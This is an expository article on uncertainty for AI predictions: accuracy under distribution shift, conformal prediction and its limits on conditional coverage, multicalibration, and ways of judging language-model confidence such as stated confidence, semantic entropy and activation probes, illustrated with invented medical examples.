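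The network might answer "yes" to 5.8% of a new hospital's X-rays, compared with 13% in the original test. Fewer patients may have a collapsed lung, while sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The base rate must then be 1%, as at the screening clinic, so the accuracy is 94.9% and a "yes" is right 15% of the time. Alternatively, "yes" images may have become rarer, but each is as likely as before to show a collapsed lung. Then a "yes" is still right 65% of the time, and the accuracy is 96.4%. The share of "yes" answers is the same in both cases, so estimating how often a "yes" is right requires knowing which kind of change took place.

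Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the old labeled data and the new images, leave only one possible P(Y | X). So no single method can work for every kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(Y | X) stays the same, which lets them reweight the old results to match the new mix of images, as in the example of the portable machines.

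Newer methods are more useful within these limits. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates improve if they use both a network's confidence and how widely its answers spread over the classes. The method stayed reliable when some classes were moderately more common than others. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the confidence scores separately for each class and estimates performance class by class. That suits the invented network, whose "yes" answers are much less reliable than its "no" answers. But the proof applies to these methods too, so a good estimate from unlabeled images can't rule out a change in what the images mean.

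### Labeling a fresh sample

The most dependable check is to find the correct answers for some of the hospital's own recent cases. The doctor's department could give a CT scan to the next 100 patients without a drain who get a "yes". Finding them would take about 1,600 X-rays if the mix of patients were the same as in the test set. If 15 of the 100 have a collapsed lung, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 23%, which is enough to show that the original test's 29% is too high for this hospital.

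The department should scan all 100 patients or a random sample of them. If doctors order scans only for patients with worrying symptoms, the sample will probably overstate how often a "yes" is right. Checking "yes" answers can't reveal missed cases, so the department also needs a random sample of "no" answers. If it checks 300 of these and all are right, the department can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most about 1% of "no" answers are wrong.

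The department can check the network on a fresh sample without assuming anything about how the hospital differs from the test set, but it must still assume that future patients will resemble those in the sample. Google Flu Trends would have passed such a check in its early years, but its estimates later became inaccurate. The department should therefore repeat the check periodically, and whenever it buys a new machine, changes how it treats patients or installs a new version of the network.

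## What can be guaranteed about a single prediction

The estimates so far, such as the 29% for a "yes" without a drain, are frequencies in groups of cases. A doctor might prefer a guarantee about her own patient that holds however the network works. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, comes close to this by replacing the network's single answer with a set of answers, which is guaranteed to contain the right one in at least, say, 90% of cases. But the 90% is an average over patients, and statisticians have proved that no useful method can guarantee it for each patient without further assumptions.

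### How conformal prediction works

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, for a classifier with softmax scores:

1. Train the network and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on n labeled cases from outside the training set, called the calibration set. For each case, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the softmax score of the correct label.
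3. Choose α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right answer. Sort the error scores from low to high and take the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose softmax score is at least 1 − q.

Suppose a network has three possible answers, "collapsed lung", "pneumonia" and "healthy", and a calibration set of nine X-rays. The softmax scores of the correct labels are 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10, so the error scores run from 0.02 to 0.90. If α is 20%, the cutoff is the eighth-lowest error score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.65. The set for a new X-ray therefore contains every answer with a softmax score of at least 0.35. If the new scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains only "collapsed lung". If they are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, it contains "collapsed lung" and "pneumonia".

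Such sets contain the right answer 80% of the time if the new X-ray and the other nine all come independently from the same population. The ten error scores are then equally likely to fall in any order (statisticians call such cases exchangeable), so the new X-ray's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The set misses the right answer only if that score is ninth or tenth lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 10. In general, the probability of including the right answer is at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two error scores are equal.

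This argument doesn't depend on how good the network is. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of answers, just large enough to include the right answer at the required rate. The argument does require new patients to come from the same population as the calibration cases, which a hospital has to check separately.

The guarantee can be nearly useless when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the original X-ray network still gives its uncorrected scores of 0.97 for every "yes" and 0.99 for every "no", and we use the 10,000 test images as the calibration set.

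| Coverage requested (invented example) | Set after a "yes" | Set after a "no" | Sets with the right answer, all images | Sets with the right answer, after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | "yes" | "no" | 94% | 65% |
| 95% | "yes or no" | "no" | 98.5% | 100% |
| 99.5% | "yes or no" | "yes or no" | 100% | 100% |

A doctor who requests a 90% guarantee gets the single answer "yes" for her patient, which is right 65% of the time, as before. If she requests 95%, she gets "yes or no", which gives her no new information.

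In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out that a program can reach 90% coverage on a two-class task in very different ways. It might give one correct answer in 80% of cases, both answers in 10% and one wrong answer in 10%, or it might give both answers in 90% and one wrong answer in 10%. When they merged seven kinds of skin lesion into "benign" and "malignant", most of the sets became uninformative. They also criticize researchers who keep only cases where the set has a single answer and treat those answers as more accurate. Such answers often are more accurate, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them separately.

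### Coverage on average and for each patient

Write C(X) for the set or interval that the method outputs for input X. Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage,

P( Y is in C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where both the patient and the outcome are random. The doctor would like conditional coverage,

P( Y is in C(x) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α for every x,

where the patient is fixed and only the outcome is uncertain.

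*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 units. If her intervals have 95% marginal coverage, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If 4% of her patients are under 25 and the intervals are right for 99% of the others, they are right for 0.96 × 99%, or about 95%, of all her patients.

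Real systems show milder versions of this. Mehrtens and colleagues applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. Coverage was on target overall, but too high for ordinary moles and too low for the other six kinds, including melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They used an error score that adds up the softmax scores from the top answer down to the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this score because the simpler score tends to cover hard groups too rarely, but it didn't solve the problem here.

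*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited programs that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease and found the same pattern. Coverage was too high for most patients, whose course was easy to predict, and too low for high-risk groups, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. With a target of 90%, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points when each set has 100 cases, and about one point when each has 1,000. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter threshold, chosen so that coverage with the hospital's own calibration set reaches a minimum level with high confidence.

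### Why no method can cover every patient

Barber and colleagues explain that, without assumptions, no method with useful intervals can guarantee conditional coverage, a result they credit to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). This is because a patient unlike any seen before may respond differently from even the most similar patients.

Suppose a method is guaranteed to have 95% coverage for every patient in any population, and it predicts that a new patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 units. Suppose also that a second population differs only in patients almost exactly like this one, whose blood pressure rises by 30 units. Such patients are so rare that a sample would almost certainly include none, so the method would have the same data and output the same interval for both populations. But in the second population, the interval has to include a rise of 30. The same argument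 works for any other number, so the interval would have to include them all. Formally, the interval's expected length is infinite for almost every patient, provided each exact combination of patient details has zero probability of recurring.

A useless method does satisfy the requirement. It outputs every possible value for a random 95% of patients and nothing for the rest.

A hospital might settle for less and ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of its patients, such as 10%. There is a simple way to get this, which is to raise the average coverage to

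1 − αδ = 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%.

The intervals then miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all of those patients belong to a single group that makes up 10% of patients, the intervals miss 5% of that group.

Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do essentially better. Roughly, this is because each patient's outcome could be fixed in advance by their details, however random the outcomes look, and data cannot rule this out if no two patients have the same details. In such a population, the patients whose intervals are wrong form a group that can be defined by listing their details. If this group made up more than 0.5% of all patients, adding other patients until it reached 10% would give a group with more than 5% errors.

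How useful the predictions remain at higher coverage depends on the task. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of cases requires 99.95% coverage, and those intervals are 78% wider than 95% intervals. That might be acceptable for blood pressure, but for the invented X-ray network, even 99.5% coverage means answering "yes or no" for every image.

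### Intervals for the probability itself

A set of answers isn't quite what the doctor wants. If similar-looking patients sometimes have a collapsed lung and sometimes don't, "yes or no" may be the only honest set, but she would still like to know whether the probability is 10% or 60%. One of the same researchers, Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether a method could give an interval for this probability,

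π(x) = P( Y = 1 | X = x ),

without assumptions. With Y = 1 meaning that the network's answer is right, π(x) is the probability that the user has wanted from the start, apart from anything she knows that isn't in the input.

Barber requires only that a 90% interval contain π(X) for 90% of patients on average, not for each one. But she proved that if the probability of seeing exactly the same input twice is zero, the interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. As with the two kinds of rainy world described earlier, the data look the same whether each outcome was decided by chance or fixed in advance. If it was fixed, the true probability equals the outcome, so the interval has to contain the outcome just as often.

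Suppose the true probability is 0.5 for every patient. Write g(s) for the chance that the interval includes the number s. Barber's argument shows that if someone draws a random number between 0 and 1 whose average is 0.5, independently of the data, the interval must include it at least 90% of the time. One such random number is s or 1 − s with equal chances, so

½ g(s) + ½ g(1 − s) ≥ 0.9 for every s.

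The interval's expected length is the average of g over all s from 0 to 1, which is at least 0.9 out of a possible 1. A method that ignores the data can do as well by outputting "between 0% and 100%" nine times in ten and an empty interval the tenth time.

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of cases, so even ten million X-rays would not lower the minimum. The minimum is smaller when the probability is closer to 0 or 1. Barber's formula gives an expected length of at least 0.30 if every answer from the network has a 94% chance of being right, and at least 0.86 if the chance is 65%.

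The theorem is consistent with good estimates of the probability. If the chance is 50% for every patient, a good model may estimate it to within one percentage point. But without assumptions, nobody can use the data to show that the estimate is that close.

The condition that inputs don't recur is realistic for X-rays, since two are practically never identical in every pixel. It fails if the input is only a few facts, such as age group and sex. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied what happens in between. If there are M equally likely inputs and n cases, repeats are rare when M is much larger than n², and the intervals stay wide. When M is much smaller than n², the intervals can shrink as n grows, with a length of the order of

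M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

With 10,000 possible inputs and 10,000 cases, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Repeated inputs help because two patients with the same input and different outcomes show that the input didn't determine the outcome.

This is also why the predictive values in the earlier tables have narrow margins of error. If the only input is the network's answer, the test set contains 1,300 cases with the same input, "yes", so the 65% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

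### Guarantees for groups named in advance

Developers can guarantee coverage within a group if they choose the group before they see the results. For groups that don't overlap, they can do this by running conformal prediction separately in each. Only 29% of the invented network's "yes" answers are right when there is no drain, so 90% coverage for those answers requires the set "yes or no". That guarantee is valid, but the 29% figure is more useful to the doctor.

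Calibrating each group separately helps little when a group is small. With a target of 90%, a group needs at least nine calibration cases before its prediction sets can leave out any answer. The invented test set has eight "yes" answers for patients with both a portable X-ray and a recent biopsy, so the prediction set for these patients would always be "yes or no". The researchers who audited the Alzheimer's programs restored coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases, or for some rare combinations of risks. Mehrtens and colleagues add that if a hospital had enough data for every combination, it might do better to use the data to improve the network.

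Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle groups that overlap. Instead of one threshold q for everyone, each patient's threshold is a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. Their method fits these adjustments to the calibration cases and the new case together, trying each possible answer for the new case. For every named group G, coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if the error scores vary continuously, at most

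1 − α + (number of groups) / [ (n + 1) × P(G) ].

With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage in a group that makes up 5% of patients is between 90% and 94%. For a group that makes up 0.3%, the upper limit on coverage is above 100%, so the formula doesn't rule out sets that contain every possible answer. A version that adds some randomness to the sets achieves exactly the target coverage.

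The guarantee also holds under some changes in the mix of patients. If bedside X-rays are four times as common at a hospital as in the calibration set, coverage still holds, provided the developers named "bedside" as a group and the images are otherwise the same and relate to diagnoses in the same way. But naming "bedside" and "biopsy" does not guarantee coverage for patients in both groups unless the developers also name that combination. For much broader sets of possible changes, exact coverage is impossible, and the method instead estimates how far coverage falls short.

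Choosing a very large family of groups to protect can bring back the original problem. One natural family has a group for every image and every distance, containing all X-rays within that distance of that image. Barber and colleagues proved that, with n cases and inputs of at least 2n + 1 numbers, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee for this family requires prediction sets as large as those needed to protect all groups above the minimum size. With 10,000 cases, this applies to any image with more than about 20,000 pixels, and a 1,000 by 1,000 image has a million.

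Protecting more groups usually makes the prediction sets larger. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that on hospital records, ordinary conformal prediction reached its overall coverage target but fell short for several clinically important groups. Several methods designed to protect such groups improved coverage for them, but often produced much larger sets.

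### Calibration in millions of groups

Multicalibration applies the same idea to probabilities. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a model multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each one. In each group, about 65% of the patients to whom the model gives a 65% probability of having the condition must have it.

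Multicalibration was introduced because ordinary calibration can hide unfair treatment. A bank could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its forecasts for the community would be calibrated, but it would turn down members who were very likely to repay. A multicalibrated model can't do this if the collection of groups it is calibrated on includes one that picks out those members.

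The collection can be very large, and its groups can overlap. With 50 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are about 3.7 million groups defined by four of them, such as "over 80, portable machine, no drain, recent biopsy". The training procedure looks for a group in which patients with similar predictions have an average outcome that differs from those predictions, shifts the predictions, and repeats. It can start from any existing model without making it less accurate, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

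The groups must be definable from the recorded data, and each must make up at least a set share of the population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered protecting every subgroup, however small, but this would require essentially perfect predictions for individuals, which a small sample can't provide.

The procedure also needs more labeled cases than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 1% takes about a million cases, compared with 10,000 for ordinary calibration and 100 trillion for the original 2017 algorithm, which needed about 1/ε⁷.

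This measure multiplies each group's error by the group's share of the population, so it can be 1% even when predictions are off by 20 points on average in a group that makes up 5% of patients. Anyone using a multicalibrated probability for one patient therefore needs the error within that patient's group, not the weighted figure.

### Assuming that similar cases behave alike

The impossibility results no longer apply if probabilities change only gradually from one patient to similar ones. The outcomes of a patient's neighbors then provide information about that patient. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, analyze a form of conformal prediction that gives weight only to calibration cases near the new one. A wide neighborhood mixes in patients who are too different, while a narrow one contains too few. With the best compromise, the gap between actual and promised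 coverage for a patient shrinks roughly as

n^( −β / (2β + d) ),

where d is the number of measurements per patient and β, which is at most 1 here, describes how smoothly the error scores change between similar patients.

With β = 1 and 10,000 cases, this gives 0.10 for two measurements per case and 0.46 for ten, again ignoring constants. Reducing the 0.46 to 0.10 would take a trillion cases. For the raw pixels of an X-ray, the formula gives practically no guarantee.

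The proof also assumes that no region of possible patients is too sparsely populated, and the doctor can't determine the right β directly from the data. Smoothness is doubtful for X-rays, because a chest drain changes only a small part of the picture, but in the invented test set it separates "yes" answers that are always right from ones that are right 29% of the time. A method that measured distance by medically relevant features could avoid this problem, but someone would have to know which features are relevant.

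Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, avoid the smoothness assumption by limiting how many neighborhoods can have poor coverage. They choose in advance how to draw neighborhoods at random and, in the version they recommend, keep the average squared error rate across them at or below α². Let r be the share of neighborhoods where the sets are wrong at least 20% of the time. With α = 10%,

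r × 0.2² ≤ 0.1², so r ≤ 25%.

At least three quarters of neighborhoods therefore have coverage above 80%. An ordinary average guarantee would allow half of them to fall short. Using cubes instead of squares lowers the share that can fall short from 25% to 12.5%, but useful intervals then require much more data.

Lee and Ren tested their method on simulated data in which part of the input range was five times as noisy as the rest. With a crude error score that gave every case an equally wide interval, ordinary conformal prediction was wrong too often for some inputs, probably those in the noisy part. Their method widened the intervals, which reduced the errors for most inputs. When the error score accounted for the noise, the two methods gave similar intervals and both worked well across the whole range, so a better model of which cases are hard may help as much as a stronger guarantee. The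 doctor still can't tell from the guarantee whether her patient is in one of the neighborhoods with poor coverage.

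## Judging an answer from a language model

Suppose the doctor's patient is on heparin, a blood thinner, and the doctor asks a language model which drug reverses it. The right answer is protamine. Suppose also that the model scored 94% on a benchmark of medical questions. That figure is even less useful to her than the X-ray network's 94% was.

Unlike the X-ray network, the language model does a different task for the doctor than in its test. Benchmark questions are usually short, and many come with four answers to choose from. The doctor writes her own question, adds details about her patient and gets a reply in free text. Her question doesn't come from the same population as the benchmark questions, so the benchmark's margin of error doesn't apply to it.

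The reply will also contain more than one claim. It might give the drug, the dose, how fast to inject it and which side effects to watch for. If a reply makes ten claims, each is right 94% of the time and the errors are independent, then all ten are right in 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of replies. Without assuming independence, the figure could be anywhere from 40%, if no reply contains more than one error, to 94%, if every reply with an error gets all ten claims wrong.

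A language model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewording the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The paper attributes the drop to the models having partly learned the published wording. Even a question with identical wording can get different answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

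### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is probably harder for models than the easy questions people ask every day.

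The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They all scored 100% when only the best of four tries counted. But when a group of four questions counted only if the model got all of them right on every try, the five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%, although it had scored at least 98.5% when only its best tries counted.

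The top five models' errors were not spread evenly. To pass a group, a model must answer four questions correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 right answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the groups. The five passed about 86%, so all their errors fell in the other 14%, where they were wrong about 21% of the time (3% divided by 14%). Although the average accuracy is 97%, a user whose question resembles those in the passed groups can rely on the answer almost completely, while one whose question resembles those in the failed groups has roughly a 79% chance of a right answer.

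Asking again would often have exposed these errors, but some errors persist when the question is repeated. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests how well models see. On 461 of its 2,876 questions, including 62% of all questions that involved counting, all eight models were wrong in all three runs. Repeating one of these questions or switching to another of the eight models would not have produced the right answer, though a user might still have noticed a problem if the wrong answers differed.

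### The probability of the wording

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, softmax gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply:

P(reply) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

This looks like the confidence score of an X-ray classifier, but it applies to one exact sequence of words. Suppose the model has these probabilities of giving each reply to the doctor's question:

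| Reply (invented) | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Protamine" | 40% |
| "Protamine sulfate" | 30% |
| "The antidote is protamine" | 20% |
| "Vitamin K" | 10% |

The model names protamine 90% of the time, but its most likely reply has a probability of only 40% because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Longer replies have lower probabilities even if nothing in them is doubtful. A reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 12%, and much of the other 88% may belong to other wordings of the same claim. A long reply has too many possible wordings for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities.

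Even the 90% is only the probability that the model will name protamine. It would be just as high if the model had learned a common mistake.

For multiple-choice questions, the wording problem mostly disappears, because researchers can compare the probabilities of the answer letters alone. They can also avoid it by showing the model its own answer, asking whether the answer is true, and taking the probability of the token "True". But token probabilities can mislead if the model reasons in writing before it answers, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the model has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

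### Asking the model how sure it is

The doctor can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that this percentage is just more generated text. A model has learned how people express confidence, which may not match how often the model is right. That is a good reason to test stated confidence before relying on it, but the percentage could still be informative.

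Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favorable results afterwards. The models answered five sets of questions, on subjects such as science, logic and reading, and stated how likely their answers were to be right. In a sixth set, the models judged answers that the researchers supplied. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

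The gap depended on difficulty, so subtracting nine points from every stated figure would not correct for it. Models were overconfident on logic problems, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, and most were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. But these sets also differ in subject, so the researchers built a test in which only the difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and the age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability.

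The models were overconfident when a guess had to be within one year, with an average stated confidence of 34.2% and a true probability of 9.6%. They were underconfident when it had to be within 20 years, with an average stated confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern, which psychologists also find in people, to noise. If stated confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it changes too little when a task gets harder or easier.

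The same test separated models that write out their reasoning at length from ordinary chat models:

| Predicting age at death | Mean true probability | Mean stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Correlation of stated and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 3.7% | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 15.0% | 0.48 |

The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, but the reasoning models stated their confidence much more accurately. Comparing only how often the guesses succeeded would have missed this difference. Models may have seen the life tables in training, though, and a question about lifespans gives unusually clear signs of how hard it is, while the doctor's question about heparin gives few.

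The researchers also compared stated confidence with token probabilities in three of the chat models. The two had similar calibration errors, though the error was often slightly lower for stated confidence. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the question several times and see how often the answers agree. To avoid counting different wordings as disagreement, a second program first groups the replies by meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in a 2024 paper in *Nature* to detect made-up answers, summarizes the spread:

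entropy = − sum over meanings of p × log(p),

where p is the share of replies with that meaning. If all ten replies name protamine, the entropy is 0. If eight name protamine, one names vitamin K and one names something else, it is 0.64. Ten different answers would give 2.30.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) score each sentence of a long reply separately. They generate more replies to the same question and have another model check which of them contradict the sentence. If three of ten new replies contradict a sentence stating a drug's dose, that sentence gets a confidence of 70%. Another sentence, which names the drug, might get 100%.

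They used these scores to test 13 models on 11 sets of questions, and found that phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" did not have a stable meaning for a model. For GPT-5, the average confidence linked to a phrase on one set of questions predicted the confidence of new sentences using that phrase with an average error of 11 points on the same set and 26 points on other sets. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but the confidence linked to its phrases also varied little from one phrase to another. A doctor who learns what "probably" means in a model's answers about drugs can't assume that it means the same in its answers about law.

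Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers is a good way to catch some invented ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three answers would have had reason to distrust them, even without knowing the correct date.

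They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten tries, the model answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. Two different answers give an entropy of at most 0.69, hardly more than the 0.64 in the protamine example, where the majority was right. If all ten tries had given 2, the entropy would have been zero. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, so it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

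A later paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows roughly how common such errors are. Four models each answered 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The researchers then had each model answer twice and judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first one counted; otherwise, the model abstained. The table is calculated from the paper's published scores.

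| Model | Right / wrong, answering normally | Share of given answers right | Right / wrong, answering only if consistent | Share of given answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 72% | 61% / 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 53% | 42% / 14% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 51% | 36% / 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 55% | 34% / 20% | 63% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5, along with some right ones. But a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong. In most of these cases the model presumably made the same mistake twice, though it may also have misjudged whether its answers were consistent. More than two tries would probably catch more errors, but not those the model always repeats.

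One test of a language model's answer is to ask the question in different words and count how many paraphrases lead to the same answer. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tried this with simple factual relations and found that the resulting scores were badly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

### Predictors trained on internal activations

Researchers can also train a small program to predict whether an answer will be right, using the language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally. To train it, they need questions with known answers, as they do for any other correction of a confidence score.

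Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what such training teaches. They had ten fairly small open models answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. They trained each model, together with a predictor that reads its last layer, to estimate the probability that the model would assign to the right option. Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the predictor's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with it on topics held out of the training set. Part of the gain may come from reading activations instead of asking for a number, since the researchers introduced this change along with the training.

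They then compared the predictions with the models' consistency, defined as

1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / log(number of options).

If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, whether or not the favored option is right. But its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favored option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

For one model trained and tested on medical questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictor gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training ones, whereas the medical test covered specialties missing from the training set.

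To check that similarity was the reason, the researchers took predictors trained on arithmetic and tested them on questions about science and medicine. These predictors also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions followed accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training data.

A predictor can apparently learn that a model is bad at a certain kind of sum. On unfamiliar topics, it can rely only on how strongly the model favors an answer, so, like repeated sampling, it can miss confident errors. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because a model can learn a falsehood from its training data as firmly as a truth. Their models were small and didn't reason in writing, so larger ones may do better.

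Models trained at larger scale to state their confidence also do worse on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the stated confidence of the replies that agreed with the majority answer. Its training method reduced the calibration error of this average from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. The error on unfamiliar questions after training was therefore still slightly higher than the error on familiar questions before training.

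### Calibrated scores that don't help

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, judge a confidence score by the decisions it leads to. Suppose a user trusts an answer only if its score is above u, which is high for risky tasks and low for harmless ones. They define the score's usefulness as

[ (1 − u) × right answers trusted + u × wrong answers rejected ] / [ (1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers ],

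and average it over all values of u from 0 to 1. A perfect score gets 1.

If a model is right half the time, scoring every answer 0.5 gives no calibration error and a usefulness of 0.75. Scoring right answers 0.75 and wrong answers 0.25 gives a calibration error of 25% but a usefulness of 0.94, because any threshold between the two scores separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Ranking the two methods by calibration error therefore puts the less useful one first.

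The researchers trained predictors on the activations of six language models and compared these predictors with the models' own probabilities, before and after recalibration. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

| Averages over six models | Calibration error | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions: own probability | 17% | 0.72 |
| General-knowledge questions: recalibrated | 7% | 0.79 |
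| General-knowledge questions: activations | 7% | 0.83 |
| Choosing software tools: own probability | 22% | 0.53 |
| Choosing software tools: recalibrated | 2% | 0.78 |
| Choosing software tools: activations | 7% | 0.87 |
| Summarizing papers: own probability | 15% | 0.66 |
| Summarizing papers: recalibrated | 8% | 0.77 |
| Summarizing papers: activations | 8% | 0.77 |

For choosing tools, the activations gave a more useful score than recalibration did, although the recalibrated score was better calibrated. For summaries, the activations added nothing, so whether a predictor is worth training has to be tested on each task.

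A score can do well on the usual measures even if it doesn't depend on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score that depends only on how hard the question is. It had almost no calibration error, and it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 83% of the time, since right answers are more common on easy questions. But if the model answered the same question with "protamine" once and "vitamin K" once, both answers would get the same score.

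Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of scoring confidence in a model's answers, based on token probabilities, stated confidence, activations and separate predictors, on 11 language models and four collections of open-ended questions. For most methods, the scores changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions or the model put the same answer differently, but they also changed little when the answer itself changed. The doctor can therefore take a steady score as a sign of how hard her question is, but she shouldn't use it to choose between two conflicting answers. The researchers left out methods that compare repeated answers because their test relied on the same kind of comparison.

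### What post-training does to confidence

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people or programs judge to be good.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because it minimizes log loss, as Kalai and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. But calibration here means that the model's probabilities match its training text, and some of that text is false. If 70% of the relevant texts repeat a myth, a calibrated model will repeat it about 70% of the time.

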